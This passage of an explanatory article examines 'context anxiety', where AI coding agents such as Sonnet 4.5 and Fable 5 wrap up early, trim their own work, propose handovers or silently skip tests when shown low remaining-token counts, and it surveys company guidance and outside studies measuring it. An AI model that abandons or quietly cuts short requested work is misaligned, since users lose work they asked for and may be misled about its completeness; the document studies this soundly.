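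On BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for answers, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Stopping early could explain why Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a larger budget, but so could writing poor summaries. Anthropic offered the result as evidence that later models were better at choosing what to remember. On a related test, BrowseComp-Plus, giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its score from 60.4% to 67.2%, which suggests that lost information was at least part of its difficulty.

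Anthropic concluded more broadly that every part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Identifying the outdated ones takes some care. When Rajasekaran cut his harness back radically, he could no longer match its earlier performance or tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, he could stop dividing the work into separate stages.

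Anthropic later did the same with its own product, Claude Code. For models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, it removed over 80% of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

*Scaling Managed Agents* used the lesson to introduce a hosted service for running agents. The service stores the full record of a session outside the context window, so a later harness can recover details that a summary left out. Anthropic was therefore selling a product that fitted its conclusion, though its engineers had also built resets and then discarded them.

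### Did Opus 4.5 receive the same messages?

If Opus 4.5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, did not receive the API's messages about how much context remained, that may partly explain why it no longer hurried.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about which models have context awareness. *What's new in Claude 4.5* listed six, including Opus 4.5, but a version of *Context windows* from the time of Opus 4.6 named only Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The October 2026 version added Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and stated that Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models do not receive context-awareness messages. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were in neither group.

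The list of six models looks like a mistake. It includes Sonnet 4, although the same page presents context awareness as an improvement of Sonnet 4.5 over Sonnet 4. The page lists the same six models for the memory tool and for clearing old tool results, so someone may have copied the list. A third-party coding tool's documentation on Docs.rs also names only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but its developers probably took that from Anthropic.

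Opus 4.5 therefore probably did not receive the messages. If so, Anthropic's comparison changed both the model and the information it received, and either change could have caused the improvement. A developer could test this by having the harness add the same token counts to Opus 4.5's sessions. If Opus 4.5 still worked to the end, the change of model would explain the improvement. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 did receive the messages, so their results could also help separate the two causes, but Anthropic has not published how often they stopped early.

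### The countdown in later models

A milder form of the behaviour reappeared in Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warned that in very long sessions the model could occasionally suggest a new session, offer to summarise and hand over, or trim its own work. This happened most often when the harness showed a countdown of remaining tokens. This makes the rival explanation for Opus 4.5 more plausible, since a visible token count could still trigger the behaviour in a much more capable model.

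Anthropic wrote in *What's new in Claude 4.5* that updates on token usage help "prevent premature task abandonment", but it later advised developers to avoid showing token counts to Fable 5 where possible. For harnesses that have to show a count, the newer guidance suggests reassuring the model that it has "ample context remaining". Like Cognition's million-token setting, this changes the model's estimate of its remaining context without adding any. If a session has used 190,000 of 200,000 tokens, the reassurance is true only if the harness can compact the session.

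For models that don't receive the automatic messages, Anthropic offers task budgets, an optional beta feature that lets a developer give the model an explicit budget. In the shop example, a developer could set one to limit spending on a minor bug, or leave it off if finishing the repair matters more. With the automatic messages, the stated budget was the size of the context window, regardless of how much the job mattered.

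Models still stopped early after the messages were withdrawn. A prompt in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still includes the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long." In November 2026, Anthropic listed early stopping in long agent prompts among the differences between Haiku 5.5 and its predecessor. But models stop early for other reasons too. Fable 5.1 sometimes announces its next step without taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested.

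Cognition has grown more confident in long sessions. The headline of Anthropic's 2026 interview with Alberti was that Cognition trusts Fable 5 to work through the night. The interview is a customer story on a supplier's website, but it suggests that any remaining tendency to stop early was manageable in Devin.

### What outside researchers measured

No study outside the two companies seems to have counted how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early in long coding sessions. Other makers of coding agents, such as Cursor and HumanLayer, do not appear to have published rates either. Researchers have measured related behaviour in puzzles, document research and web searches.

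In *Lost in Context*, researchers at MIT gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solutions ranged from 7 to 4,095 moves, all within the models' output limits. A panel of language models checked the six models' reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the available tokens. The researchers counted a failure as driven by context anxiety if the model gave up while making such a claim.

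| Model | Share of its failures driven by context anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Cognition had not noticed context anxiety before Sonnet 4.5, yet in this study the older Sonnet 3.7 showed far more of it. This is probably because the two groups observed different things. Cognition saw the model hurrying near the end of long sessions, whereas in this study the behaviour was refusing to write out thousands of moves. The detector also relied on explicit statements, so it would miss a model that silently skipped its tests.

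Models that expressed context anxiety overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. The researchers asked for these estimates after each attempt, so the figures can't show that the wrong estimate came first and caused the model to give up. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when context anxiety was present, after adjusting for the model and the difficulty of the puzzle. Correct answers were also 54% longer, which is hard to reconcile with the shortcuts that Cognition saw.

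The researchers also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such statements. On seven-disk puzzles, the detected rate of context anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy only rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle to two out of 30. On five-disk puzzles, the model solved 83.3%, while a comparison model trained on all the correct solutions, including those with such statements, solved 46.7%. This suggests that models can learn the behaviour from examples, and that developers can reduce it by choosing the examples carefully.

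An experiment at NVIDIA came closer to the conditions in Devin. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, let four models decide when to compact. The models researched questions about US government finances and competed in machine learning contests, with context budgets between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens. A live indicator showed them how full the context was, and they received a warning near the limit.

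With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the first warning by giving its answer, while the other three models mostly compacted and carried on. An agent with enough evidence should answer, so Opus did not necessarily stop too soon. But at small budgets it scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness compacted it. Opus used the compaction tool in 4% of tasks, compared with 42–53% for the others. Anthropic's later Opus models do not normally receive a token count, so the NVIDIA harness supplied the kind of cue that Anthropic advises developers to withhold from Fable 5.

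The instructions also affected when the models compacted. Devoto and colleagues had told them to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Opus first compacted at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget, or about 20,000 tokens. Its accuracy did not change as much, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also compacted earlier, scored about eight points lower than with the harness's own compaction at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above.

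Some agents have the opposite problem. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict during a task how much more of their budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stopping earlier would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed attempts. Training a model never to stop early could therefore make it waste more tokens on tasks it is unlikely to complete.

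Agents can also ignore their budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.24 with a budget of 100, because it stopped when it found a plausible answer. Stopping early therefore doesn't by itself show context anxiety. A better sign is behaviour that changes with the stated budget when the task stays the same, as it did when Cognition switched on the million-token window.

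### The dispute over the word "anxiety"

Some readers objected to the name. In the Substack newsletter post *The model that learned to worry*, fischerafael wrote that Sonnet 4.5 had developed something that "looks a lot like anxiety. It's not." A model can learn in training that jobs usually end soon after the number of remaining tokens gets low, and then wrap up when it sees a low number. The word "anxiety" invites people to imagine an emotion that this explanation does not require.

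The usual defence of the word "anxiety" is that it only names a behaviour. That is fair for Rajasekaran's use of it, since engineers can observe a model wrapping up early and try to prevent it without deciding whether the model feels anything. The defence works less well for *Lost in Context*, which describes models as worrying and doubting themselves, although its detector only identifies statements about limits.

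The name has also become less precise as more people have used it. Cognition used it for hurrying near a supposed limit, the MIT researchers used it for giving up on a puzzle as too long, and Devoto and colleagues used it for compacting while plenty of space remains.
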